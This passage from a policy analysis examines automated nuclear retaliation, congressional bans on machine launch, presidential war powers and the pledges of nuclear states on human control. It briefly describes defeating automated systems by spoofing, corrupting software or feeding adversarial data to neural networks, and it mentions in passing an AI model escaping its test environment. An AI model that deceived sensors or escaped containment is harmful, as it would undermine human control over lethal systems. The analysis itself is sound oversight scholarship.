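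Announcing the system would not prove that it was real, because its important features are in software, which a government can describe but not easily demonstrate. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out the window for the other driver to see. A test launch would show that the rockets worked, but not that officers were unable to stop them. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a government would be very unlikely to share its source code, because that could reveal a weakness, and that it might bluff to gain the benefits without the risks. They think an enemy might back down even if it only half believed the claim, though this would be a smaller improvement on human retaliation, which an enemy already half believes.

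If leaders can turn an automated retaliation system off, an enemy may expect them to do so at the last moment, as Schelling expected of governments that claimed to have no choice. Removing the off switch would make the threat more credible, but then nobody could stop a mistaken launch.

### Deception and accidents

An enemy who believes an automated system would retaliate can try to defeat it. If the system fires only after it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leadership, an attacker might kill the leaders and keep sending signals that appear to come from them. The attacker might also jam the launch order or corrupt the software months in advance. A third country that wanted a war between two others could try to trigger the system. Horowitz and colleagues note that carefully designed false data can make trained neural networks misidentify things with high confidence.

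Human command systems are open to cyberattacks too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. If a country automated its launch decision, an enemy who got into the software might be able to cause or prevent a launch without deceiving anyone.

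Suppose that terrorists explode a nuclear bomb in a capital city during an international crisis. The sensors detect light, radiation and a shock wave, and communications with the leadership fail. This meets all the machine's conditions for retaliation, so it attacks a country that had nothing to do with the bomb. Surviving officers could ask why there was only one explosion, or listen to the other country's denial, but the machine would do either only if someone had prepared it for this case.

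The same problem arises if a single foreign missile crew launches without authorization. Schelling argued for an automatic threat on the assumption that the enemy controlled its own actions. The threat cannot prevent a launch that the enemy's leaders did not choose, and carrying it out would cause a second disaster.

### Retaliation without a machine

Submarines at sea would probably survive a surprise attack, but their crews need a valid order before they can retaliate. The US Navy's E-6B aircraft can relay that order by trailing an antenna wire several kilometers long. It can also launch land-based missiles if the underground control centers no longer work. Horowitz and colleagues suggest adding drones that stay in the air for long periods and relay messages if satellites fail, and networks that repair themselves after an attack.

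These measures automate the delivery of an order but leave the decision to people. The United States has done this since 1968, when the Strategic Air Command Control System entered service. A person had to activate it and initiate the message, but the system could then send the message even if an attack destroyed the command centers.

Pre-delegation, which several American presidents used during the Cold War, would deny an attacker much of the benefit of killing the president. An officer with this authority might disobey, panic or act too early, but could also question an attack that made no sense.

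Schwartz and Horowitz argue that nuclear states can most reliably protect themselves against automated threats by strengthening their ability to retaliate after an attack. They add that this would make automation less tempting for countries that fear losing their leaders. The United States already has submarines at sea and airborne command posts, so the case for an automatic US system rests mainly on evidence that orders might not reach the submarines.

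### Shorter warnings and slower machines

Lowther and McGiffin would reply that faster and stealthier missiles could destroy the command system before anyone used the backups. This objection is serious for backups that are on the ground at known locations or need several minutes to get moving, but weaker for aircraft already in flight and submarines at sea.

Countries without such forces may have more reason to worry. Horowitz and colleagues expect that a state will accept more of the risks of automation if it doubts its ability to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz add that AI may speed up conventional war, so a weaker country might fear defeat or the death of its leaders before it could respond. But if a country's few missiles would not survive an attack, it needs better-protected missiles more than a machine to fire them, unless it is prepared to let the machine launch on warning.

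The argument that automated retaliation makes the world safer is stronger for a slow system. Soviet leaders who received an ambiguous warning faced pressure to launch their weapons before they could be destroyed. Perimeter was supposed to ease that pressure by assuring them that someone would retaliate even if they waited and were killed. By some accounts, after detecting an explosion and receiving no order to halt, it would wait between fifteen minutes and an hour before passing launch authority to its duty officers. The system could reassure Soviet leaders without the Americans knowing about it, so keeping it secret made sense.

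The argument is persuasive, but it applies only to the loss of the leadership. An American president who was sure that retaliation did not depend on his survival would have less reason to act on a warning that might be false. If he feared losing missiles in their silos, however, a system that waits for explosions would not help, because by then the missiles may be gone. Submarines address that fear. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would not give the president more time to check a warning, because it would respond to incoming weapons and so might act on that warning itself.

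The claim that Perimeter made Soviet leaders more patient is also hard to verify. It comes from former officers, and there is no well-documented case of a leader who held back from launching because of the system. Giving leaders a reason to wait also doesn't require an automatic launch. A system that left the last step to surviving officers, as Perimeter reportedly did, would probably comply with Section 1638 and with the Senate committee's proposed ban.

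### Facts that would decide the question

It would be most useful to know how many American weapons would survive a surprise attack and still be able to receive an order. Exercises could help measure this. Officials could remove the president, the main command centers and a growing number of communication links from an exercise without warning the participants. They could then record how long it took to find a successor, and what share of the submarines and bombers received a valid order within an hour, six hours and a day. If nearly all received one, automation could add only a few percentage points to the chance of retaliation. If many did not, the government would need to know how much of the gap it could close with more aircraft, better radios or pre-delegation.

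Intelligence about foreign war plans would also help answer this question. If Russian or Chinese planners already assume that American submarines would retaliate, automated retaliation would add little deterrence. The case for automation would be stronger if they thought an attack on the leadership could prevent retaliation.

An automatic system's rate of mistaken launches is the hardest thing to measure. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is one in a thousand each year, and the system would reduce it by a tenth. On average, it would prevent one attack every 10,000 years. If a mistaken launch is as bad as the attack it might prevent, the system does more good than harm only if it launches by mistake less often than that. To be 95 percent confident of such a low rate, engineers would need about 30,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch. They could simulate those years on a computer,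 but the simulation would include only the faults, accidents and deceptions they had thought of.

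## Could a statute bind the president?

A president might decide that automated retaliation was worth the risk of a mistaken launch, and a law against it would then matter only if the president had to obey it. No court has decided whether Congress can control how a president uses nuclear weapons the country already has. Congress has a much stronger claim to refuse to fund an automated launch system that nobody has built.

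### Two powers over the same weapons

Article II of the Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the army and navy. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and support armies, provide and maintain a navy, and make rules for governing and regulating both. Congress also controls the money that pays for them.

The president's power is strongest when the country is under attack. In the Prize Cases, the Supreme Court upheld Abraham Lincoln's blockade of southern ports at the start of the Civil War, although Congress had not declared war. The Court reasoned that a president must "resist force by force" without waiting for legislation. But no law forbade the blockade, so the case does not show that Lincoln could have defied such a law.

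The Atomic Energy Act lets the president order civilian agencies to deliver nuclear weapons to the military for whatever use he considers necessary for national defense. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) cites this provision as a sign that his control of the weapons rests partly on statute. Congress could presumably take back whatever part of that control it gave him.

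### Jackson's three categories

In 1952 President Truman ordered the government to take over private steel mills to keep them producing during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion is now the usual starting point for disputes between a president and Congress. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action. If Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight" where both may have authority. If he acts against a statute, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

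A president who armed an automatic launch system now could claim that the Atomic Energy Act authorized it. His opponents would cite Section 1638, which declares a policy of positive human action but doesn't prohibit anything. If Congress banned such systems, his power to arm one would be at its lowest ebb because he would be acting against the will of Congress.

A president who challenged such a statute would have few precedents to help him. Mulligan (2017), in *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum, found no case in which a court had struck down a statute for intruding on the president's power to conduct military operations. The nearest example is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court let the president disregard a law about passports because he alone decides which foreign governments and borders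 the United States recognizes. That case concerned diplomacy, and the Court did not extend its ruling to war.

Presidents can also cite an 1866 opinion by Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". The Court quoted a related passage approvingly in 2006. But the government lost both cases because it had detained or tried prisoners in ways that statutes did not allow, so Chase's remark is persuasive but not binding. In 1804, the Court held that a statute limited the navy's power to seize ships, even though the president might have had that power if Congress had not legislated.

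### Existing weapons and unbuilt machines

Lawyers who oppose limits on nuclear use compare them to orders on a battlefield. Robert Turner argued that Congress could not direct a president to move a unit from one hill to another, and so could not tell him whether to use a weapon already in the arsenal against an armed enemy. Allan Ides disagreed, arguing that Congress's power to raise and regulate forces includes deciding their general uses. Others add that if Congress can refuse to create a weapon, it can also create one with conditions attached.

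The Senate debated this question in 1972, when William Fulbright proposed to forbid the first use of nuclear weapons without the approval of Congress. Senator Jacob Javits had no doubt that Congress could keep a weapon out of the arsenal, but he was unsure whether it could tell the president when or how to use one already there. The Senate rejected the amendment by 68 votes to 10, though much of the debate concerned other objections.

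Javits's distinction strengthens the case for banning machine launch early. The United States has no known system of this kind in service, so Congress could refuse to fund its development and installation, as it could for any other weapon. The 2023 bill would bar money "to use" such a system, which might not apply until the system was already in the arsenal, the stage at which Javits had doubts. Wording that covered development would be constitutionally safer.

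In *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, Rudesill (2021) argues that changes in Supreme Court doctrine, military planning and historical scholarship over thirty years have strengthened the constitutional case for congressional limits. He drafted a model Nuclear Forces Control Act to show what those limits could look like. Mulligan (2017) was more cautious and found no clear answer on whether a statute could bind the president's use of weapons already in the arsenal.

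### Compared with a ban on first use

The first-use bill sponsored by Markey and Lieu would restrict a president much more. Its 2017 version would prohibit a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized such a strike in the declaration. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War, and its authorizations of force after the September 2001 attacks and before the invasion of Iraq would not have met this requirement. The bill would apparently stop a president from using nuclear weapons even against an enemy that had attacked the United States with conventional forces. Mulligan identifies this as a likely constitutional weakness because the president has the power to repel attacks.

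In November 2017, a congressional committee examined limits on a president's unilateral use of nuclear weapons for the first time in more than forty years, according to DiPippa's *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*.

A ban on autonomous launch would leave the president free to order any strike he can order now. It therefore looks more like a rule about military procedure, which Congress has clear power to write, than an instruction about how to fight.

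A president's lawyers would reply that the ban restricts him where his powers are greatest, in responding to a nuclear attack. The first-use bill would stop applying once the president determined that an enemy had launched a nuclear strike first, whereas a ban on machine launch would apply mainly to retaliation. The lawyers could claim that only an automatic system guarantees a response if an attack kills the president.

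The strength of that claim depends on whether successors or surviving commanders can get an order to the submarines. If they can, the ban removes one method of retaliation and leaves others. If they cannot, the ban starts to look like a limit on the president's ability to defend the country at all.

### Pre-delegation since Eisenhower

Presidents have already planned for a dead or unreachable commander in chief. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower authorized the military to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft without a new order from him. He approved a broader authorization in May 1957. By the end of 1959, senior commanders had received detailed instructions that allowed them to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies when there was no time to consult the president or no way to reach him.

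In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a commander who faced a large Soviet military action and could not contact the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy kept the arrangement anyway. Lyndon Johnson tightened it in 1968 so that commanders could no longer answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The government began to declassify the main documents only decades later. Whether any such authority exists today is not public.

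Arming a machine resembles pre-delegation in that the president acts before an attack and the launch then happens without him. His lawyers could argue that presidents have pre-delegated launch authority since Eisenhower without asking Congress. Long practice carries weight in constitutional disputes, mainly when Congress knew about it and accepted it, but these instructions were secret and most members had never heard of them. Presidents also issued them when no statute prohibited it, so the practice is weak evidence that a president may act against a statute that does.

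Automated launch also differs from the permission Eisenhower gave commanders, because they could decline to use it, whereas an armed machine launches when the conditions in its order are met.

If a court nonetheless treated arming the machine as delegation, Congress would have a good case for a ban. The federal statute on presidential delegation, 3 U.S.C. § 301, lets a president delegate powers the law gives him to department heads and to officials who require Senate confirmation. That second group includes senior commanders, but neither group includes a computer. Congress also sets the ranks of officers and the rules of military justice, so it would not be unusual for it to require that only people hold launch authority.

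Treating autonomous launch as a conditional order helps the president more. His lawyers could argue that he made the military decision himself and that Congress was forbidding him to give a type of order, which comes closer to interfering with the "conduct of campaigns". The same argument could help him evade the Senate committee's draft, because the draft does not specify when a person must decide.

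None of the proposed bans would forbid a president to pre-delegate launch authority to people. That weakens any claim that a president needs an autonomous launch system, because he could give the authority to an admiral in an airborne command post instead. A ban also carries a risk, because a president who wanted assured retaliation might respond by giving launch authority to more officers, and Bundy's warning would apply to each of them.

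### The executive branch on spending conditions

Executive branch lawyers have long claimed that the president has broad control over how military forces operate. In 1941 Jackson himself, then attorney general, wrote that the commander in chief could "dispose of troops and equipment" to promote the country's safety. In 2001 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, concluded that the president alone decides the method, timing and nature of a response to terrorism. A law that banned one method of response would conflict with that opinion. Many scholars reject the opinion, however, and the department has distanced itself from some of its work from that period.

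A 1996 opinion from the same office is closer to the launch bill because it dealt with a spending limit. A House bill would have barred money for placing American forces under United Nations command. The office objected that Congress may not "unduly constrain or inhibit" the president's decisions about military missions, even through a condition on funds. The Supreme Court has accepted in other fields that Congress cannot use funding conditions to avoid constitutional limits. In 1946 it struck down a law that withheld the salaries of particular officials, because the effect was to punish them without a trial.

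A funding bar is therefore not automatically constitutionally safer than a prohibition. If the president has an exclusive right to choose how to launch existing weapons, Congress cannot remove that right by refusing to fund the launch computer's operation. Congress's control over spending helps most when it is deciding whether to buy the computer.

President Trump has already raised this objection to conditions on nuclear spending. When he signed the fiscal 2026 defense act in December 2025, the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) singled out two of its sections. One restricted funding until the administration reorganized units responsible for nuclear weapons platforms, delivery and communications. The other, section 1638, is unrelated to the AI provision with the same number in the previous year's act. It restricted funding for the office of the Air Force secretary until Congress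 received notice that certain authorities had been delegated. Trump said he would treat both sections in line with his "exclusive constitutional authorities as Commander in Chief".

Those conditions were milder than a ban on a method of launch, so the same administration would probably object to a ban too. But a signing statement cannot cancel a law, and this one does not show that the administration later disobeyed either section, since presidents often record such objections and then comply.

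### Money spent against a ban

The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to spend or commit more money than Congress has made available. If Congress has barred spending on an activity, the amount available for it is zero, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, regards any spending on it as a violation. The head of the agency must report the violation to the president and Congress. Officials responsible for it face discipline up to dismissal. Anyone who knowingly and willfully broke the law can be fined up to $5,000 and imprisoned for up to two years, though nobody appears ever to have gone to prison for it.

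In 2014, for example, the Obama administration sent five Taliban detainees from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American sergeant. An appropriations act barred spending on such transfers without thirty days' notice to Congress, which the administration did not give. GAO found that the Pentagon had violated both that act and the Antideficiency Act by spending $988,400 on the transfer. The administration argued that enforcing the notice requirement would have interfered with the president's constitutional responsibilities. The detainees had already left by the time GAO issued its finding, and no one was prosecuted.

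The Justice Department reads the Antideficiency Act more narrowly than GAO does, and has argued that it covers limits in appropriations laws but not in other statutes. On that reading, violating the free-standing 2023 bill or a clause in the NDAA would not carry the act's penalties. A prohibition that never mentions money may not trigger them on either reading. Putting the prohibition in an appropriations act would settle the question, but it would then normally expire with that year's funds.

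No fine would deter a president who believed that missiles were on their way. The act could have more effect years earlier, when contracting officers and accountants would have to approve payments for an autonomous launch system. They could lose their jobs for breaking the law, and a president would find it hard to build such a complex system without them.

### Lawsuits and refused orders

Courts would probably avoid the question. A plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete personal injury that a court could remedy. Mulligan's memorandum lists several failed challenges to military action. In 2000 an appeals court held that members of Congress lacked standing to sue over the air war in Yugoslavia. A judge dismissed a soldier's challenge to his deployment to the Persian Gulf in 1990 as a political question, and a challenge to the Iraq war failed in 2003 because it came too early.

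A whole chamber of Congress may have a better chance of being allowed to sue than its individual members do. In 2020 an appeals court allowed the House to sue over money that the Trump administration had moved to a border wall without the House's consent. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside after the administration changed, so it is no longer binding precedent. Even a successful suit over a launch system would take months, so it might stop the system's construction but not its use.

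A court-martial could provide another test. Suppose an officer refuses to connect a launch computer to the missiles and the military prosecutes him for disobedience. He could argue that the statute made the order unlawful. Military law presumes that orders are lawful, so an officer who refuses one takes a serious risk unless the illegality is clear. A ban would make it much clearer than Section 1638 does. The naval case of 1804 would also help him, because the Court held the captain liable for damages even though he had followed the president's instructions.

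The government would respond to the ban with a legal opinion calling it unconstitutional. Jack Goldsmith, who once led the Office of Legal Counsel, doubts that executive branch lawyers would restrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons. He writes in *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, published by Executive Functions, that the current administration is "organized to bless" the president's legal conclusions. He also doubts that subordinates would refuse an order because it was illegal.

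Goldsmith sees some possibility that subordinates would simply disobey a launch order, because many people stand between the president and a launch. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to check with him before carrying out a launch order from Richard Nixon. In another version, he told them to check with either him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Historians still dispute the story. A president who could launch by machine would not need subordinates to cooperate at the moment of launch. A ban would keep them in the process, so it would provide some restraint on a reckless president even though it does not limit his authority.

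### Finding a secret breach

Congress has to know about a violation before it can respond. The law requires the Pentagon to report annually to the defense committees on its most secret projects, known as special access programs, and to notify them before starting a new one. The defense secretary can restrict the most sensitive information to the senior member of each party on those committees. Fewer than a dozen members might therefore know about an automatic launch system, and they could not discuss it with their colleagues or the public.

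Trump's signing statement objected to many sections that required reports to Congress, including one about sensitive national security programs that fail or are compromised by an outsider. He reserved the power to withhold information that could harm national security or reveal internal deliberations. He has also told federal contractors to notify the White House, and coordinate their answers with it, when Congress requests information on their government work, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

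Schiff's 2026 bill would give Congress another source of information. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes the bill's confidential and anonymous channels for reporting misuse of AI and its protections for people who use them. An engineer on a secret launch project could then report a problem without first persuading a superior. The 2023 bill has no similar provision. A simple addition would be a yearly statement, signed by the defense secretary and the head of STRATCOM, that no system can launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision after the warning. A false statement would put both at personal legal risk.

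Congress can also withhold something officials want until they cooperate. The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 draft would cut the Air Force secretary's travel money by 15 percent until the service delivers an overdue plan for maintaining its land-based missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Office of Management and Budget has objected to a similar limit on senior officials' travel in the House bill, which suggests that officials find these limits at least a nuisance. Such limits work when Congress knows a report is missing, but they cannot reveal a program it has never heard of.

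### The floor on land-based missiles

Congress already limits what presidents may do with nuclear forces. Defense acts have long barred spending to reduce the number of deployed land-based missiles below 400 or to lower their alert level. These clauses have typically covered "preparing to reduce" as well as reducing, so the Pentagon cannot spend a year preparing reductions and then present Congress with a finished plan. They have also made exceptions for maintenance and safety, which let crews take a missile offline for repairs.

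The alert-level clause is a useful precedent because it deals with how the military operates weapons it already has. If Congress can require missiles to stay ready to fire, it is harder to argue that Congress has no say in how people fire them. The precedent is limited, though. Presidents have generally wanted about 400 missiles on alert anyway, so no serious dispute has tested the clause. Congress can also check compliance easily by counting missiles in silos, whereas it would need access to secret software to find out whether a launch circuit waits for a person.

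### Undoing each kind of rule

The proposals differ in how much work a later president would have to do to escape them.

| Legal form | Example | What it takes to undo | If a president ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | A new review or a classified instruction | No law is broken |
| Statement of policy in a statute | Section 1638 | Repeal by Congress, though he can act against it without repeal | Criticism and hearings |
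| Yearly funding bar | A rider in an appropriations act | Nothing, if Congress fails to renew it | Antideficiency Act penalties |
| Permanent funding bar | The 2023 bill | Repeal, or a later law that provides the money anyway | Penalties under GAO's reading but not the Justice Department's |
| Permanent prohibition | The Senate committee's draft, if it has no end date | Repeal, or a later law that makes an exception | Officers have grounds to refuse, but there may be no financial penalty |

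An executive order would be slightly firmer than a posture review, but the next president could revoke it with a signature. A discussion at Brookings of safeguards on nuclear use noted that an administration may disregard a statute it considers unconstitutional, and that a process that leaves the decision within the executive branch is less likely to provoke that objection. An order that officials follow could therefore protect more than a stricter statute they treat as void. But this assumes that the president wants the rule, and the bill's sponsors are worried about a president who doesn't.

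Repealing a statute normally takes a majority in the House, 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the president's signature. If the president vetoes the repeal, 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep the ban in force if every member votes. Enacting a ban over a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. A ban is therefore much easier to keep than to pass against a president's wishes, so it makes sense to pass one while the president has no particular reason to oppose it.

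Congress can repeal even a permanent rule when opinion there changes. A 1993 law with no end date banned research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. In 2003 the George W. Bush administration wanted to study such weapons. It asked Congress to lift the ban and argued publicly for the change, and Congress repealed the ban in that year's defense act.

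## Would a US law change what other nuclear states do?

A US ban would apply only to American weapons. Eight other countries have nuclear weapons, and a mistake in any of their warning systems could also start a war. Britain and France have promised human control on the same terms as the United States, China has agreed to a narrower promise, and Russia has made no known promise about AI. A US law would make the American promise easier to believe, but it would do less to change other governments' reasons for automating a launch. Nobody has found a good way to check what those governments' software does.

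### What the nine nuclear states have promised

The United States, Britain and France made their promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. They pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. Like the US policy sentence of the same year, the pledge covers warning and advice as well as launch. It is a political commitment, so any of the three could drop it without breaking a treaty. The conference ended without an agreed document because Russia objected to the final draft.

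China's promise dates from a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, after which the White House announced that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The statement covers only the decision, so China could let software assess an incoming attack and recommend a response without contradicting it, as long as a person then decided. The two leaders signed no treaty, and it was unclear at the time whether further talks would follow.

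Russia joined the other four recognized nuclear states in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Each said it intended to maintain and strengthen its measures against unauthorized or unintended nuclear use, according to the full text in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*. A launch by a machine that mistook a false alarm for an attack would surely be unintended. But the pledge does not require a human decision to launch, and Russia could argue that Perimeter, its system for retaliating after the loss of its leaders, complies with the pledge. Russian nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but leaves open whether he may make that decision in advance and let sensors trigger the launch.

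North Korea has gone furthest in the other direction. Under its 2022 law on nuclear forces, an attack that endangers the command system will trigger a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided beforehand. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers with standing orders would launch the strike. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership in a war, so Kim Jong Un has an obvious motive to advertise that his death would not prevent retaliation.

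| State | Public position | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | People control the actions that inform or carry out a decision | Joint conference paper of 2022, not binding |
| China | People control the decision itself | Leaders' statement of 2024, not binding |
| Russia | The president decides, with no known pledge about AI | Presidential decree, which he can change |
| India | Civilian leaders authorize retaliation, with no known formal pledge about AI | Government statement of 2003 |
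| Pakistan | A command authority under the prime minister controls the weapons, with no known formal pledge about AI | Statute |
| Israel | It neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons | None |
| North Korea | Kim commands the forces, and a planned strike follows "automatically" if the command system is in danger | Statute of 2022 |

The Indian and Pakistani rules probably imply a human decision, because the people who wrote them assumed that a committee of ministers and officers would meet. The rules do not exclude software that influences what the committee hears. Israel could hardly describe its launch procedures without admitting that it has nuclear weapons.

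### Wider declarations

In February 2023, the State Department published a political declaration on military AI that other governments could endorse. It included the human-control sentence from the 2022 joint paper. The department left that sentence out of the November 2023 version, which it released with the first group of endorsing states. The findings of the 2023 launch bill cite the February wording, so they were out of date within about six months. The change did not affect US policy. The department may have thought that a nuclear clause was of little use to the many endorsing states without nuclear weapons, but dropping it also removed an easy way for other nuclear powers to endorse human control.

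Similar language appeared in the non-binding "Blueprint for Action", adopted in September 2024 at a conference on military AI in Seoul. Nearly 100 countries took part, including China, but China did not sign, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Xi accepted the shorter sentence with Biden. The blueprint covers far more than nuclear weapons, and China may have objected to the broader wording or to something else in the document. Its refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence that it wants machines to make launch decisions.

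In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly took up a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. It calls for human control and oversight of those systems and urges nuclear states to publish policies requiring both. In committee, about 115 countries voted for it, fewer than ten voted against, and more than forty abstained. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Three of those four had already promised human control, so opposing the resolution did not necessarily mean supporting machine launch. General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are only recommendations. The vote does show that nuclear states prefer to set their own rules rather than accept them from countries without nuclear weapons, just as the Pentagon prefers its own rules to ones imposed by Congress.

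### The letter to Trump

On 15 September 2026, before Xi's state visit to Washington, Lieu and Markey asked President Trump in a letter to get Xi to commit China "to the same principle that the United States already follows", according to IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026). "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself," they wrote. They did not accuse China of building a system that could launch one by itself.

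The letter bases the American position on Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act, a provision that Lieu's office credits to the two lawmakers. They wrote that the United States "already requires" that AI not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle of a human in the loop. That overstates the section, which declares a policy but doesn't prohibit anything. A Chinese negotiator who read it could fairly ask why China should promise more than Congress has required of the Pentagon. An American president would have a better answer if the Senate committee's ban became law.

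Xi had already affirmed human control with Biden, so the letter's request was one China had shown it could accept. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) had similarly proposed in May that Trump reaffirm the commitment and move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where specialists could deal with the details.

### What the autumn talks produced

At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to keep talking about AI. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). According to the fact sheet, Trump also argued for arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China. The fact sheet does not address who or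 what may launch a nuclear weapon. The Chinese account included the general principle that "AI must be kept under human control", as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports. Trump may have raised the lawmakers' request in private, but neither side announced a result.

The people running the dialogue may be part of the reason. China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead it under the two countries' trade consultations and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Neither man is responsible for nuclear forces. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described plans to share AI testing methods and set up a direct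 alert channel for serious incidents. Those plans are better suited to incidents such as a company's model escaping its test environment than to the command of nuclear missiles.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding would cover nuclear strikes along with other major operations, so it goes well beyond the 2024 sentence, which dealt only with nuclear weapons.

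It is weaker in other ways. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure "that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The specific promise about military operations therefore comes from one American official in a television interview, whereas both governments published the substance of the 2024 sentence. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says the two sides still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. "Involved" is a low standard, since an officer who armed a system three days before it fired might meet it.

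Vladimir Putin joined the other two leaders in Shenzhen later that day. Their joint declaration reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan used this formula in 1984, and the United States and Soviet Union adopted it jointly in 1985 (Ozimek, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, 2026). The three countries also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the declaration does not mention AI or set a date for the dialogue, and Putin said it forces nobody to comply. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the reaffirmation positive but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy".

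The promised dialogue is still the most natural place to raise autonomous launch with Russia, which takes no part in the US-China talks on AI. As of early December 2026, the 2024 sentence remained China's most specific published commitment on nuclear launch, and Russia had published no equivalent.

### Would a law make the promise more believable?

In November 2023, Markey said new laws were necessary whether or not Washington and Beijing reached an agreement, because nothing Xi told Biden would be binding, The Washington Times (2023) reported. That is a reason for the United States to bind itself, but it does not show that doing so would influence China.

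Foreign governments have little reason to believe a bare promise of human control, since a government hiding an automatic launch system would make it about as readily as an honest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese analysts see a 20 percent chance that the United States has a secret system. They think an administration without one would promise human control 95 percent of the time, and an administration with one would do so 90 percent of the time. After hearing the promise, they should lower their estimate only to 19 percent.

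A statute would be more informative if it made a secret system harder to run, for instance if contracting officers refused to approve illegal payments. If the analysts think an honest administration would accept such a law 80 percent of the time and a dishonest administration 40 percent, its passage should lower their estimate to about 11 percent. A ban with yearly certification to Congress would persuade foreign analysts more than one without it, and a signing statement that reserved the president's right to ignore the ban would undo some of the effect.

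A Chinese law against autonomous launch would be weaker evidence of Chinese military practice than a US law would be of US practice, because China's legislature does not independently check the Communist Party leadership, which controls the armed forces. A Russian law would have largely the same weakness. If the United States passed a ban and asked either country for an equivalent, it would have to ask for evidence other than a law.

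There is some historical reason to hope that other nuclear states would follow. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from ships, without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. Neither side could fully check what the other did, and American officials later accused Russia of not finishing its part.

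The history of biological weapons is less encouraging. Richard Nixon gave up the American program in 1969, which helped bring about the 1972 treaty banning these weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own program, partly because Soviet officials doubted that the Americans had really stopped. The treaty had no inspections to show either side what the other was doing. A ban on machine launch could fail in the same way.

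Perimeter suggests that fear of attack influences other states more than the American example does. The United States had no system that fired on sensor data, but Soviet leaders wanted Perimeter because they feared a decapitation strike. An American ban on such systems would not have removed that fear. China may also face growing time pressure. BusinessLIVE cites a Pentagon estimate that China would probably hold many of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030. A Chinese leader who expected American missiles to destroy China's silos would have a motive to speed up launch procedures, whatever Congress had enacted.

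A US law might still remove a reason for Russia and China to automate their own nuclear launches. If the United States let an automatic system launch nuclear weapons, Russian and Chinese officers who wanted their own could cite it as a precedent, and their leaders would have to plan for its false alarms.

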